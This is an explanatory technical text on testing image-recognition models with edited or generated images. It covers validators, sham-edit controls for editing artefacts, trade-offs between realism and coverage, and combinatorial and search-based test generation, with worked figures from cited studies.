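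Some images need expert judgement. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) studied photographs of power-line equipment that had been edited to add rain, fog or snow. Two trained labellers could reject distorted pictures, but only the company's experts could tell whether a cracked insulator still looked cracked. The labellers disagreed on about 13% of the images, which the researchers discarded. Testers should report how many images they exclude this way, because the remaining images are easier to judge.

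The size of the sample limits what a clean result can show. If none of n randomly chosen images is invalid, the true share could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. That is 26% for ten images and 1% for 300.

### Automatic validators

Since human checks are slow, researchers have built *validators*, programs that accept or reject test images. Some use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. SelfOracle, for example, measures how badly the network rebuilds each training image and fits a curve to these errors. It rejects any test image whose error is above a threshold that only a chosen share of training images would exceed. Riccio and Tonella set this share at 0.01%. They compared the judgements of 220 people with those of SelfOracle and a validator by Dola and colleagues, which uses a second dataset to set its threshold.

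The validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average. A program that accepted every image would have done better, agreeing about 88% of the time, because people judged most of the images to be valid.

| Test images | Dola and colleagues' validator (%) | SelfOracle (%) | Accepting every image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67 | 83 | 96 |
| House numbers | 70 | 76 | 81 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87 | 87 | 87 |

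Many of the errors came from harmless differences in appearance. Both validators rejected readable handwritten digits because the background was not completely black. They also rejected nearly all of the 76 black-and-white house numbers from one program, although people could recognise 46 of them. A validator that rejects whatever looks unlike the training data is poorly suited to a test that deliberately seeks unusual images.

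On photographs, the validators had the opposite problem and accepted all 70 images, including six that people had found invalid. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to the network having learned so many small visual features from ImageNet that it could rebuild almost anything. This is the most relevant result in the table because object-editing tests also use photographs, but it covers only one class, pizza.

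*Visual information fidelity* (VIF) compares the altered image with its original rather than with the training data. It estimates how much of the information a viewer could extract from the original remains in the altered image, so an identical copy scores 1. VIF is suitable for blur or fog but much less so for object edits, because correctly deleting a bus lowers the score.

Ghobari and colleagues combine 13 such measures, including VIF and reconstruction error. Their program, HiL-TV, trains a simple classifier to predict from these measures whether people would accept an image. It keeps only the classifier's high-confidence predictions. A person then labels a small batch of the remaining images, HiL-TV retrains the classifier with the new labels, and the process repeats until every image has been accepted or rejected. This is a form of *active learning*, in which a program requests labels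 as it learns.

With equal amounts of human labelling, the combined measures were on average 4.6 percentage points more accurate than VIF alone and 15 points more accurate than reconstruction error alone. Active learning added another 7.5 points. On the power-line images, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy after people had labelled 19.5% of the images. That figure counts the human labels as correct, so the accuracy on the remaining images was

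(0.96 − 0.195) / (1 − 0.195) = 0.95.

Reaching 99% on a public set of small pictures of cars and other objects saved little work, because people still had to label 82% of the images. Both datasets contained changes to weather, lighting or image quality, so the results may not apply to images with deleted or inserted objects. Accepting an invalid image can cause a false alarm, while rejecting a valid one loses a test that might have exposed a real fault.

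For object edits, the tester can check faithfulness more directly, because the mask shows where the change should be. If the program pastes the edited region back into the original photograph, every pixel outside the region stays the same. If an editor redraws the whole picture, the tester can measure the change outside the region, allowing for shadows and reflections. Zhang and Zhang did this for their rotations. At arbitrary angles, FLUX.1 Kontext changed the background less than any other editor except their own, but it produced the requested view only 20% of the time, so an unchanged background doesn't show that the object has turned.

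## Separating model weaknesses from editing artefacts

Suppose a detector stops reporting a traffic light after a tester pastes a dog onto the pavement. The detector may do badly because dogs are rare in street scenes, which is a weakness that could matter on the road. Or it may be reacting to an *artefact*, a visible or statistical trace of the editing, such as the hard edge around the dog. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the two causes, because the edit adds the dog and the edge together. Asking people whether the picture looks natural can't rule out artefacts either, since a network can respond to differences that people overlook, such as slightly smoother texture in a filled area.

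### Five controls

The table lists the controls by how much of the editing each one takes out of the comparison, starting with the least.

| Control | Example for the inserted dog | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham edit | Paste a dog-shaped piece of pavement in the same place | Cutting, pasting and saving as the cause | Traces peculiar to the real dog, such as wrong lighting |
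| Different tool | Insert the dog with another program | Quirks of one tool | Traces that both tools leave |
| Ordinary edit of the same size | Insert a litter bin as large as the dog | Effects of adding any object there | Differences between the two cut-outs |
| Matched real photographs | Compare with real streets that contain dogs | Extra difficulty caused by editing | Other differences between the photographs |
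| Same failure in unedited data | Check whether detectors miss more lights in real streets with dogs than in streets without | Editing as a necessary cause | Other reasons why those streets are harder |

The last two controls avoid editing but lose the method's main advantage, which is that the seed and mutated images show the same street. A tester with enough resources should therefore combine one of them with a sham edit.

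A *sham edit* puts an image through the same processing as a real edit without changing the scene. To match the deletion of a person, the tester applies the person's mask to an empty stretch of pavement and inpaints that area. To match the rotation of a car, the tester cuts out the car, turns it by 37° and back, and pastes it where it was, so that the software recalculates its pixels as it would for a real rotation.

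A sham edit, which alters the image without adding or removing an object, must leave traces similar to those of the real edit. Plain pavement is easier to fill convincingly than the shop window behind a pedestrian, so a sham on plain pavement would underestimate the traces left by deleting the pedestrian. Likewise, if an inserted dog comes from another photograph, the dog-shaped piece of pavement used for the sham should also come from another photograph.

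### A blank fill is not neutral

Meivar and Avidan (2026) show in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* that painting a region flat grey to remove it also adds a signal, the grey itself. They tested ten image networks on *retrieval*, which here means finding another object of the same class in a large collection. Each network turns an object into a *descriptor*, a list of numbers, and the system returns the object with the most similar descriptor.

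Meivar and Avidan painted everything outside the object grey and computed the descriptor from the object's region only. Even so, the networks kept only 28–67% of their full-image accuracy. A network mixes information from across the image before the descriptor is computed, so the grey affects the descriptor too. When a search failed, the descriptor had typically become slightly more similar to objects on plain backgrounds than to objects of its own class. Kites, which people usually photograph against an empty sky, accounted for a third of the changed matches.

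Accuracy on the smallest third of objects fell to 20% of its original level on average, compared with 80% for the largest third, so a bad fill probably reduces accuracy more for a distant dog or traffic light than for a nearby bus.

Two of the strongest networks kept 9–12 points more of their accuracy when Meivar and Avidan blurred the surroundings instead of painting them grey. That gain disappeared when they shuffled the pixels, which preserves the colours but destroys the layout, so the blur had evidently preserved some information about the scene. They also pasted objects into random real scenes, with no artificial fill. Accuracy fell for all ten networks, and for eight of them it fell at least as far as with grey. The grey fill therefore isn't the only cause of the drop, although pasting also creates artificial edges, which may lower accuracy too.

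In the earlier test, Tian and colleagues covered the background with black, grey or white. Some of the failures they recorded may therefore have been caused by the plain background itself rather than by the loss of the original one. For the same reason, a grey patch is a poor sham control for a deletion that uses realistic inpainting.

### Repeating the edit with another tool

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used a second tool to check a large deletion study. They removed 1,306 objects, one at a time, from 307 photographs with the editor Nano Banana 2. Nineteen vision-language models and 227 people then described in one sentence what was happening in the pictures. Each person saw only one version of a scene.

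Software converted every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If d₁ to d₅ are a model's five descriptions of the original and d′₁ to d′₅ its descriptions after the deletion, the object's importance is

1 − (1/25) Σ cos(d_j, d′_k), summed over all 25 pairs,

where the cosine is close to 1 for sentences with similar meanings. The most important object in a scene is the one whose removal changes the descriptions most. The models picked the same object as people in 57–65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed in 73%. Compared with people, the models' descriptions depended more on large objects and less on whether a person was present.

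Editing could explain the result for large objects, because removing a large object leaves a larger area to fill in. Wen and colleagues therefore repeated all the deletions with MAT, an older inpainting network that works differently and sometimes leaves visible traces. All 19 models still fell short of human agreement, and the differences in what they relied on remained.

This makes a quirk of Nano Banana 2 an unlikely explanation, but both tools could still leave traces that grow with the size of the hole. The human descriptions covered only the originals and the Nano Banana 2 versions, so the repeat compared models shown MAT's images with people shown Nano Banana 2's. That mismatch could itself create disagreement.

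Wen and colleagues also checked for unwanted changes elsewhere in the picture by measuring how closely the pixels outside the widened mask matched the original. The match was only weakly related to the size of the removed object (a correlation of −0.17), and 18 of the 19 models did not differ significantly from people in how their importance scores varied with the match. This is good evidence against stray changes as the cause, but the check excludes the filled area, where most editing traces should be.

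Wen and colleagues describe their edited images as artefact-free, but their annotators only had to say whether the object was gone. Luo and colleagues, who used the same editor for most of MissingBench-Verified, did ask about signs of editing, and people often noticed them. Testers shouldn't assume that a modern editor leaves no visible artefacts.

### The same processing with a different result

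In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) provide something close to a sham edit for rotation, though they did not design it as one. They cut single objects out of MS-COCO photographs, filled the holes with LaMa, and pasted the objects back after moving, turning or resizing them. The table shows the change, relative to the original photographs, in the number of edited objects that five detectors missed.

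| Change to the object | Average change in missed objects (%) | Range across detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged | −8.5 | −12.3 to −5.4 |
| Moved | +16.4 | −0.2 to +40.7 |
| Turned in the image plane | +93.5 | +61.9 to +147.0 |
| Shrunk | +106.2 | +41.4 to +168.1 |

Most of the harm from rotation seems to come from the unusual pose rather than the editing. Moving and rotating an object both involve cutting it out, filling the hole and pasting it back. But moving objects increased detectors' misses far less than rotating them did, even though moving an object exposes more of the filled hole than rotating it in place.

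The comparison isn't exact, because the two edits used different sets of photographs and a 45° turn recalculates pixels in a way that a move does not. The results for different angles help because detectors did badly at 90° and partly recovered at 180°, although both turns treat the pixels in much the same way.

A second experiment in ContextShift pasted objects onto new backgrounds, which makes the control harder. For an object o and a type of scene c, Zlotnikov and colleagues measured compatibility by a scaled form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), the quantity that Lin and colleagues' scores track,

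NPMI(o, c) = PMI(o, c) / (−log p(o, c)),

which is 0 if the two occur together as often as chance predicts and approaches 1 if they always occur together. A pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden. Across the range of backgrounds, the detectors missed 90–227% more objects than in the original photographs. They did best when compatibility was near chance and worse at both extremes.

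The curve kept its general shape under five blending settings, from raw cut-and-paste to heavy softening, so a hard edge alone can't explain it. But when Zlotnikov and colleagues ordered the backgrounds by the spelling of their names, an effectively random order, the detectors still missed 40–126% more objects than in the originals. Some of the harm therefore evidently comes from replacing the background at all, which both leaves traces of pasting and removes the object's own surroundings. Pasting each object back into its own photograph with the same blending would separate these two effects.

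### Comparing edited images with real ones

Rajan and colleagues compared DistroFair's insertions with unedited photographs that contained equivalent numbers of objects. The table gives each service's accuracy.

| Service | MS-COCO, real | MS-COCO, insertions | Cityscapes, real | Cityscapes, insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.180 | 0.290 | 0.132 | 0.358 |
| Microsoft | 0.182 | 0.284 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
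| Amazon | 0.584 | 0.736 | 0.602 | 0.635 |

All three services were more accurate on the edited images, and Google's was 2.7 times as accurate on Cityscapes. Rajan and colleagues attribute this to occlusion, since objects in a real crowded street often hide each other, but DistroFair never places a new object behind an existing one. They conclude that the edits do not harm recognition and that degraded images did not cause the errors DistroFair found.

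The first conclusion is reasonable for overall accuracy, since the edited images were clearly not harder than real crowded ones. The second doesn't follow, because the explanation implies that accuracy includes the inserted objects, which are easy to find and so can hide a drop in accuracy on the original objects.

Suppose a service reports three of the six cars in a street, an accuracy of 0.5. DistroFair adds four cars in full view. The service reports all four but stops reporting one of the original three, so it now reports six of ten cars, an accuracy of 0.6. In a real street with ten cars, many of them partly hidden, it might report four, an accuracy of 0.4. The edited image therefore seems easier than the real one, even though the edge of a pasted car may have caused the service to miss a car it had found before. A fairer comparison would count only original objects that are equally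 visible in both sets of images.

Rajan and colleagues also acknowledge that their edits can introduce artefacts, but argue that in a large sample these should affect every class about equally. If so, the artefacts could not explain why a service does worse on one class than another. This assumption seems doubtful because DistroFair puts new objects on the ground, so their edges lie closer to cars and people than to traffic lights, and because small objects are probably more sensitive to such disturbances than large ones.

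### Finding the failure without editing

Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for their pattern in unedited MS-COCO photographs. A scene classifier labelled 4,952 photographs, and they scored how compatible each of 36,335 objects was with its scene. They sorted the objects by this score into five equal groups. Compared with the middle group, the detectors missed 29–66% more objects in the least compatible group and 8–23% more in the most compatible one. Average precision was 23–35% lower in the least compatible group and 6–14% lower in the most compatible one.

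The same pattern appears in these unedited photographs, though it is weaker than with pasted backgrounds, so editing isn't necessary to produce it. But the result doesn't show that unlikely surroundings cause the misses, because objects in unlikely places may also tend to be small, partly hidden or badly lit. For example, a car in a photograph labelled "kitchen" is probably outside the window.

Subtracting the weaker effect's percentage from the original one would not show how much of the original result was due to artefacts, because the edited images used different scenes and a different baseline.

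### When artefacts make a test easier

In the examples so far, a model fails when its answer changes, so artefacts can cause extra failures. In MissingBench-Verified, a model fails when its answer stays the same but should change, so artefacts are more likely to hide failures. A smudge where the spout used to be might help a model detect the deletion, but it is unlikely to make the model report a clearly visible spout. Leftover fragments could do that, but the annotators almost never reported a removed part as present. Artefacts are therefore a poor explanation for the models' low scores, and perfectly clean edits might lower the scores further.

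Artefacts are a much greater problem for Luo and colleagues' findings about the internal signals of Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on these signals to separate edited images from originals. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random edited image above a random original, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.89–0.94 from the second layer onwards. When the model itself had to answer without reasoning first, it scored 0.82.

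The probe's scores could mean that the model represents the missing part internally but does not use that information in its answer, or that the probe detects the editing itself. The probe was trained to separate edited from unedited images, not images with and without a part, and two results suggest that it may be detecting the editing. It already scored 0.87 at the first layer, which is early for a concept such as a missing spout. And a probe that used only a region far from the missing part scored 0.734, compared with 0.727 for one that used the part's own region. The generative editor had redrawn and resized the whole picture in most cases, so it could have left traces everywhere.

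Luo and colleagues also directly pushed the internal signals towards the average for edited images. "Not visible" answers rose from 28% to 65% on edited images, but also from 3% to 22% on originals. This shows that the signals can influence the answer, but not that they represent the missing part.

The benchmark allows a better control. Of its 175 photographs, 98 have several edited copies, each with a different part removed. A tester could ask about the handlebar in a copy with the handlebar removed and in a copy of the same photograph with the front wheel removed. Both copies are edited, so a probe that separates them can't be relying on whether an image was edited. It could still be relying on where the editing traces are, but that is a much narrower confound.

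### How much to blame on the scene

Suppose a tester has 400 street photographs in which a detector finds a traffic light. The tester makes two edited versions of each photograph. One has a dog inserted on the pavement, and the other has a dog-shaped patch of pavement from another photograph inserted in the same position. Neither the dog nor the patch covers the traffic light. The table shows how often the detector then misses the light.

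| | Fails with the sham | Passes with the sham |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with the dog | 14 | 34 |
| Passes with the dog | 6 | 346 |

The failure rate is 48/400 = 12% with the dog and 20/400 = 5% with the sham. The sham rate already includes random variation in the detector's answers, so the tester can charge 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points to the dog, or 58% of the failures. With b = 34 and c = 6 photographs that failed in only one version, and n = 400, the 95% confidence interval is

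(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 7 ± 3 points.

The 14 photographs that failed in both versions are weak evidence of a problem with dogs, so a developer should start with the other 34.

This calculation assumes that the sham leaves traces as harmful as the real edit's. Artefacts could explain the whole difference only if those around the dog caused failures 2.4 times as often as those around the pavement. A second editing tool can test the assumption. If its failure rates are 16% with the dog and 9% with the sham, the difference is still 7 points and the conclusion holds. If they are 6% and 5%, the way the first tool rendered the dog probably caused the extra failures.

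Any new object might distract the detector, so the 7 points still don't show that it failed because the scene was unusual. To check, the tester inserts a litter bin the same size as the dog, since bins are common in the reference photographs. The detector fails on 32 of the 400 images, or 8%, which leaves 4 points attributable to the dog rather than to adding any object. If 30 photographs fail only with the dog and 14 only with the bin, the same formula gives an interval from 0.8 to 7.2 points. The tester can report with some confidence that the dog caused failures, but needs more photographs to say how much its rarity contributed.

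## Trading realism against coverage

After a test, sham edits and similar controls separate real failures from false alarms. A tester can also prevent many false alarms by allowing only plausible edits, but every rule that keeps images plausible also excludes some scenes that could occur, including rare ones that matter for safety.

| Rule | Implausible image it prevents | Possible scene it also prevents |
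|---|---|---|
| New objects must stand on the ground | A car in the sky | A mattress falling off a truck |
| New objects must not overlap existing ones | A car on top of a pedestrian | A child stepping out from behind a parked van |
| New objects must belong to a class already in the photograph | A toaster at a junction | A deer on a city street |
| New objects must match the brightness of the area they cover | A sunlit car in deep shade | A white car on dark asphalt |
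| Objects may turn only to positions they could rest in | A car balanced on its bumper | A motorcycle in the middle of a fall |

Woodlief and colleagues, who use the brightness rule, say they accept a smaller range of mutations in return for images that could come from the real world. They also edit only the kinds of object that the dataset labels. They eventually want to test scenes such as overturned cars and cars crossing into oncoming traffic, but their program can only add a car, add a person or change a car's colour.

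The losses also compound. If each of the five rules in the table accepts 70% of possible scenes, independently of the others, only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of possible scenes satisfy all five.

### Counting what the tests cover

To measure coverage, a tester first lists what can vary and divides each item into a few levels. For insertions into a street, the list might be 7 classes of object, 3 counts (one, two or three new objects), 12 stretches of ground and 4 angles. That makes

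7 × 3 × 12 × 4 = 1,008

combinations, or *cells*. If 800 of them are possible scenes, coverage is the share of those 800 that contain at least one valid test.

A large set of tests can have low coverage. If a tester makes 2,000 images by adding one, two or three upright cars, the images can fill at most 3 × 12 = 36 of the 800 cells, or 4.5%. With 500 valid images, each in a different cell, coverage is 62.5%. Invalid images, such as one with a car in the sky, can't raise coverage because they don't belong to any cell.

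The percentage depends on the list. If the tester adds five kinds of weather, the 800 cells become 4,000, and the same 500 images cover 12.5%. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only between sets of tests that use the same list.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester makes 10,000 images with loose rules and 2,000 with strict ones. The model fails on 20% of the loose images, but only half of those failures are on valid images. It fails on 12% of the strict images, and 95% of those failures are on valid images. The last two rows of the table assume that making and testing an image costs 1 cent and having a person check a failure costs 50 cents.

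| | Loose rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Reported failures | 2,000 | 240 |
| Real failures | 1,000 | 228 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 12 |
| Total cost | $1,100 | $140 |
| Cost per real failure | $1.10 | $0.61 |

In this example, the strict rules cost less per real failure, whatever the price of an image or a check. Each real failure takes 8.8 images and 1.05 checks with the strict rules, compared with 10 images and 2 checks with the loose ones.

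The strict rules are also better when nobody will check the failures, for example when a company automatically blocks the release of a model that fails too often. With the loose rules, half of the failures counted in that decision would be false. Retraining on unchecked failures has a similar problem, because many of the images would have the wrong label.

The loose rules are the better choice when the tester needs failures that the strict rules can't produce. If the 2,000 strict images are the ones among the 10,000 that obey the strict rules, those rules have removed 988 false alarms but also 772 real failures, more than three quarters of the real failures. Recovering those 772 costs $960, or $1.24 each. The money is well spent if they include children stepping out from behind vans, but not if they are mostly further examples of a weakness that the strict images already exposed.

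A tester can also relax one rule at a time. Allowing overlap while keeping the other four rules lets the tests include the child behind the van but still excludes cars in the sky. Relaxing the rules separately also shows which one caused most of the false alarms.

People can estimate how many of the loose failures are real by checking a random sample. If they check 200 of the 2,000 and find that half are real, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the total number of real failures is probably between 860 and 1,140.

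### Does leaving the distribution find more errors?

The table gives the full results of Rajan and colleagues' comparison of in-distribution and OOD insertions, measured as the share of images with a counted error.

| Service | Exclusion errors, in-distribution (%) | Exclusion errors, OOD (%) | Inclusion errors, in-distribution (%) | Inclusion errors, OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.2 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 16.1 |
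| Microsoft | 15.7 | 15.1 | 24.2 | 27.8 |
| Amazon | 1.0 | 3.1 | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| All images | 5.4 | 12.5 | 14.9 | 16.9 |

The claim that DistroFair is up to 2.3 times as effective as in-distribution testing comes from exclusion errors, which rose from 5.4% to 12.5%. Inclusion errors rose by a factor of only 1.13.

Even these totals are somewhat misleading, because the two sets contain different mixtures of services. Amazon's service, which had the lowest exclusion rates, received 40% of the in-distribution images but only 28% of the out-of-distribution ones. If each service counts equally, exclusion errors rise from 6.3% to 11.9%, a factor of 1.9, and inclusion errors hardly change (15.7% and 15.9%).

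The OOD images also contain more pasted objects, which could explain some of the remaining difference. To rule this out, a tester could paste the same number of objects of the same size into both sets, for example two motorcycles where motorcycles are common and two cows where there are none.

Staying inside the distribution limits the number of tests. The same photographs gave 3,372 in-distribution images and 8,244 out-of-distribution ones, because many classes had too narrow a range to allow much variation.

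### The dispute over tests outside the distribution

Researchers disagree about whether a failure on an image far from the training data should count. Dola and colleagues, for example, built a validator to reject such images.

The best argument for rejecting unrealistic test images is that a developer who sees a model fail on one can't tell whether the model learned something wrong or never had a chance to learn. The strangeness may also come from the editing, and Woodlief and colleagues argue that a failure on an image no camera could have recorded would probably never occur in use. A team that works on such failures has less time for ones that affect users every day.

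The opposing argument is that nobody controls which images a model receives in use. Rajan and colleagues expect that developers have already checked the likely scenes but neglected the unlikely ones, which may be missing from their training data. Some of those scenes are dangerous. By 2022, according to Woodlief and colleagues, the US road-safety regulator was investigating almost a dozen crashes in which a Tesla had hit a parked emergency vehicle that had its lights flashing, and at least one person had died. A filter that removes unusual images could remove tests of scenes like these.

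The category "possible but rare" resolves much of the dispute, because the two sides partly mean different things by an invalid image. Woodlief and colleagues count an image as valid if it could come from the real world, even if it doesn't resemble the dataset. An overturned car is valid by this standard even if no training photograph contains one, but a car in the sky isn't. A learned density can't make this distinction because it may give both images a low score, so the tester needs explicit rules or human judgement to exclude the impossible scenes.

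Uncertainty about the cause of a failure also matters less once the developer knows the scene is possible. A car that fails to detect an overturned vehicle needs fixing whether the model is flawed or its data has a gap, though the cause affects how to fix it.

The remaining disagreement is about priorities. Suppose half of all street images contain a parked car and a detector misses it 0.1% of the time. That is 50 misses per 100,000 images. If one image in 100,000 contains an overturned car and the detector misses it half the time, that adds 0.5 misses. The overturned car deserves equal priority only if missing it does at least 100 times as much harm. This is plausible, because an overturned car often blocks the road and most parked cars don't, but someone has to make that judgement for every rare scene.

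### Real photographs sorted by what is unusual

Testers who want the most realism can search for real photographs of unusual scenes. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, collected photographs that differed from the training data in only one respect: the object's shape, pose, texture or surroundings, or the weather. They searched the internet for combinations such as "car" and "hotdog", then discarded photographs that were unusual in more than one way.

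Zhao and colleagues' benchmark took a lot of work for modest coverage. Five people spent over 650 hours annotating 2,632 images, or about 15 minutes per image. DistroFair makes about 117 images in 15 minutes, although nobody has checked them. Zhao and colleagues covered ten classes and left out bottles and televisions because they couldn't find enough unusual examples. Their benchmark has about 52 images for each combination of class and factor, so if a model is right on 80% of them, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about 11 percentage points.

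ResNet-50 classified 85.2% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy fell by 16.0 points in unusual weather but only 6.5 points in unusual surroundings. Zhao and colleagues suggest the classifier doesn't rely much on context. But they cropped each photograph to the box around the object before classifying it, which removed most of the context. Object detectors, which received whole photographs, were among the models that unusual surroundings affected most.

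Photographs of this kind contain no editing artefacts, but they don't show the same scene with only one thing changed. The car photographed in snow and the car photographed in sunshine are different cars on different roads, so a tester can compare average accuracy between the two conditions but can't show that the snow caused a particular failure.

### Edits that stay in the distribution

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited photographs but kept them close to the originals. They reasoned that if an edit changed both the object's size and the general character of the image, nobody could tell which change caused a drop in accuracy. They made 11 versions of each of 4,352 animal photographs by changing the background or the object's size, position or angle. They used a diffusion model to blend the object into the background and avoid the hard edges that pasting leaves.

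Two OOD detectors gave similar results for the edited images and ordinary ImageNet photographs. The Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, was 15.6 for images with random new backgrounds, compared with 35.0 for an earlier benchmark that used cut-and-paste. A control close to a sham edit added noise to the background and removed it again, with no intended change to the image. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points in 14 ordinary classifiers. This control doesn't include removing and re-inserting the object, so it provides little evidence about artefacts in the position and angle tests.

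The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for ResNet-50 and for ConvNeXt-B, which had the smallest average drop.

| Edit | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added and removed | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 4.9 |
| Object shrunk to 5% of the image | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| Object shrunk to 5% and moved | 26.5 | 12.4 |
| Object turned at random | 25.1 | 13.0 |

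Shrinking the object accounts for most of the effect in the fourth row. Moving it adds only about 5 points for ResNet-50 and 3 for ConvNeXt-B, so the row is weaker evidence that position matters than it appears.

The results show that models can fail often on images that these detectors classify as in-distribution. DistroFair would classify an image with a rotated object as OOD whenever the angle is new, so whether the same edit counts as OOD can depend on the definition. Passing an OOD detector is also fairly weak evidence of realism, since such detectors can miss changes that people notice.

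The demand for image quality reduced coverage. Li, Chen and colleagues used only animals, so their benchmark has no pedestrians for testing driving software. They chose animals partly because animals appear against less cluttered backgrounds, and they found that the diffusion models of the time generated poor images of people. DistroFair's images are less realistic, but they include crowded streets with people, cars and dogs.

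### Fully generated images

A generator that draws the whole image doesn't depend on a seed photograph, so it can in principle produce the widest range of scenes. The tester can also adjust how unusual its images are. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) studied this adjustment in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, using StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a *latent code*, into a picture.

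Let w be the code for one picture and w̄ the average code. *Truncation* moves the code towards the average:

w′ = w̄ + ψ (w − w̄),

where ψ is between 0 and 1. If one number in the code is 3 and its average is 0, then ψ = 0.6 changes it to 1.8. With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and lower values give more typical pictures.

For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they generated a digit and mixed in features of another until a classifier changed its answer. They collected 25 such failures for each setting. Two people then judged whether each image still showed the original digit. If it did, the failure was valid. Diversity is the average difference between pairs of valid images, as measured by a recognition network.

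| Setting | Valid failures out of 25 | Diversity | Starting codes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 11 (44%) | 0.194 | 504 |
| ψ = 0.9 | 12 (48%) | 0.224 | 518 |
| ψ = 0.8 | 16 (64%) | 0.215 | 461 |
| ψ = 0.7 | 14 (56%) | 0.190 | 549 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 20 (80%) | 0.152 | 455 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 17 (68%) | 0.143 | 448 |
| Adaptive | 15 (60%) | 0.252 | 161 |

At ψ = 0.6, the share of valid failures was nearly twice as high as without truncation, but diversity was 22% lower. As in the worked example, truncation removes false alarms but narrows the range of scenes. The best setting is uncertain because, with 25 images, the difference between 20 and 17 could easily be due to chance.

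The adaptive setting lowers ψ in small steps for each code and stops once the picture is acceptable, so it restricts only the pictures that need it. It produced the most diverse valid images and used about a third as many starting codes as the other settings. A tester who edits street photographs could similarly start with a strong edit and weaken it only if the result fails a validity check.

The benefit varied between datasets. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, ψ = 0.6 raised the number of valid failures from 13 to 17, but the adaptive setting gave 13 again. For pictures of clothing, 23 of 25 were valid without truncation, so there was little to gain. Merabishvili and colleagues tested images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels, so the effect on a street scene is hard to predict.

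### Searching for the smallest edit that fails

A tester can look for failures across a wide range of edits but report the mildest edit that causes each failure. A milder edit usually leaves a more plausible image. If adding one car makes the model miss a traffic light, a developer learns more from that image than from one with seven added cars.

Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, automated this search in a program named MetaVLM. It combines up to six edits to the whole image, such as a rotation of up to 5° or a small change of scale. If edit j has strength θ_j, a neutral value n_j and a largest allowed change m_j, the total size of the edits is

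Σ |θ_j − n_j| / m_j, summed over the edits in use.

If the limits are 5° for rotation and 30% for enlargement, a 3° rotation combined with a 15% enlargement has a size of 3/5 + 15/30 = 1.1. MetaVLM searches for combinations with a small size that change the model's answer a lot. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates and keeps those that no other candidate beats on both measures.

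Yousaf and colleagues compared MetaVLM with random search on 30 underwater photographs. For CLIP, MetaVLM did significantly better on 16 photographs and worse on one. For BLIP, another older vision-language model, it did better on 11 and worse on 7. Guided search is not always worth the extra effort, so a tester should try random edits first to see how easily the model fails.

The single edits that MetaVLM kept for BLIP changed the model's answer 93% of the time, compared with 38% for random edits. As with MultiTest's search, the 93% overstates how often small edits cause errors. Some of these failures may also be false alarms, because the test requires the number of objects to stay the same, but enlarging the image can push a plant or a fish near the edge out of view.

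The size of an object edit could be measured by the number of new objects, the area they cover and the angle of any rotation. A tester still needs a separate random sample of edits to estimate a failure rate.

### Testing combinations

The number of tests grows quickly when edits interact. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three edits with six levels each, including "no change", which makes 6³ = 216 combinations, or 916 if their order matters.

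A *covering array* reduces the number by including every pair of levels instead of every combination of three. Suppose a tester varies the number of added cars (a), the angle of a turned car (b) and the position of a dog (c), each with levels from 0 to 5. Setting

c = (a + b) mod 6,

which means the remainder after dividing a + b by 6, gives 36 tests. Every pair of levels from any two of the factors appears exactly once. The array will expose a failure that always occurs with a particular pair. But if a failure needs a particular combination of all three, the array has only a one in six chance of containing it.

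TestifAI predicts the missing results instead. If a model is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of images after each of three edits separately, and the edits act independently, it should be right on

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%

after all three. Real edits often interact, so Arif and colleagues trained a statistical model on the results for one and two edits and used it to predict the results for three and four. Over five image and language tasks, the error in the overall accuracy estimate was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer queries to the models under test.

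The method was tested on edits such as blur and contrast, not on object edits, which may interact in less regular ways. For example, inserting a dog that hides part of one car can change which of two other cars a detector keeps. The low error is also an average over many combinations, so the prediction for one rare combination could be much worse. A prediction also doesn't give the developer a failing image to examine. The method is useful for deciding which combinations to test first, but a tester should still run the ones that matter for safety.

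### What neuron coverage is worth

Many programs measure coverage inside the model instead of in the scene. *Neuron coverage* is the share of the model's neurons that the tests activate. A program can compute it automatically without a list of classes or positions, but it needs access to the network's internal signals, which commercial services don't provide.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on this and related measures. Programs in this field rely on the assumption that tests with higher coverage are more likely to find errors. Guo and colleagues list the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem, so a high score is not yet good evidence of a thorough test.

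Dola and colleagues' results suggest that a program could also raise its neuron coverage score by making images less valid. Arif and colleagues add that neuron coverage doesn't correspond to changes a person would recognise. A tester who knows that 80% of the neurons were active still doesn't know whether any image contained an overturned car.

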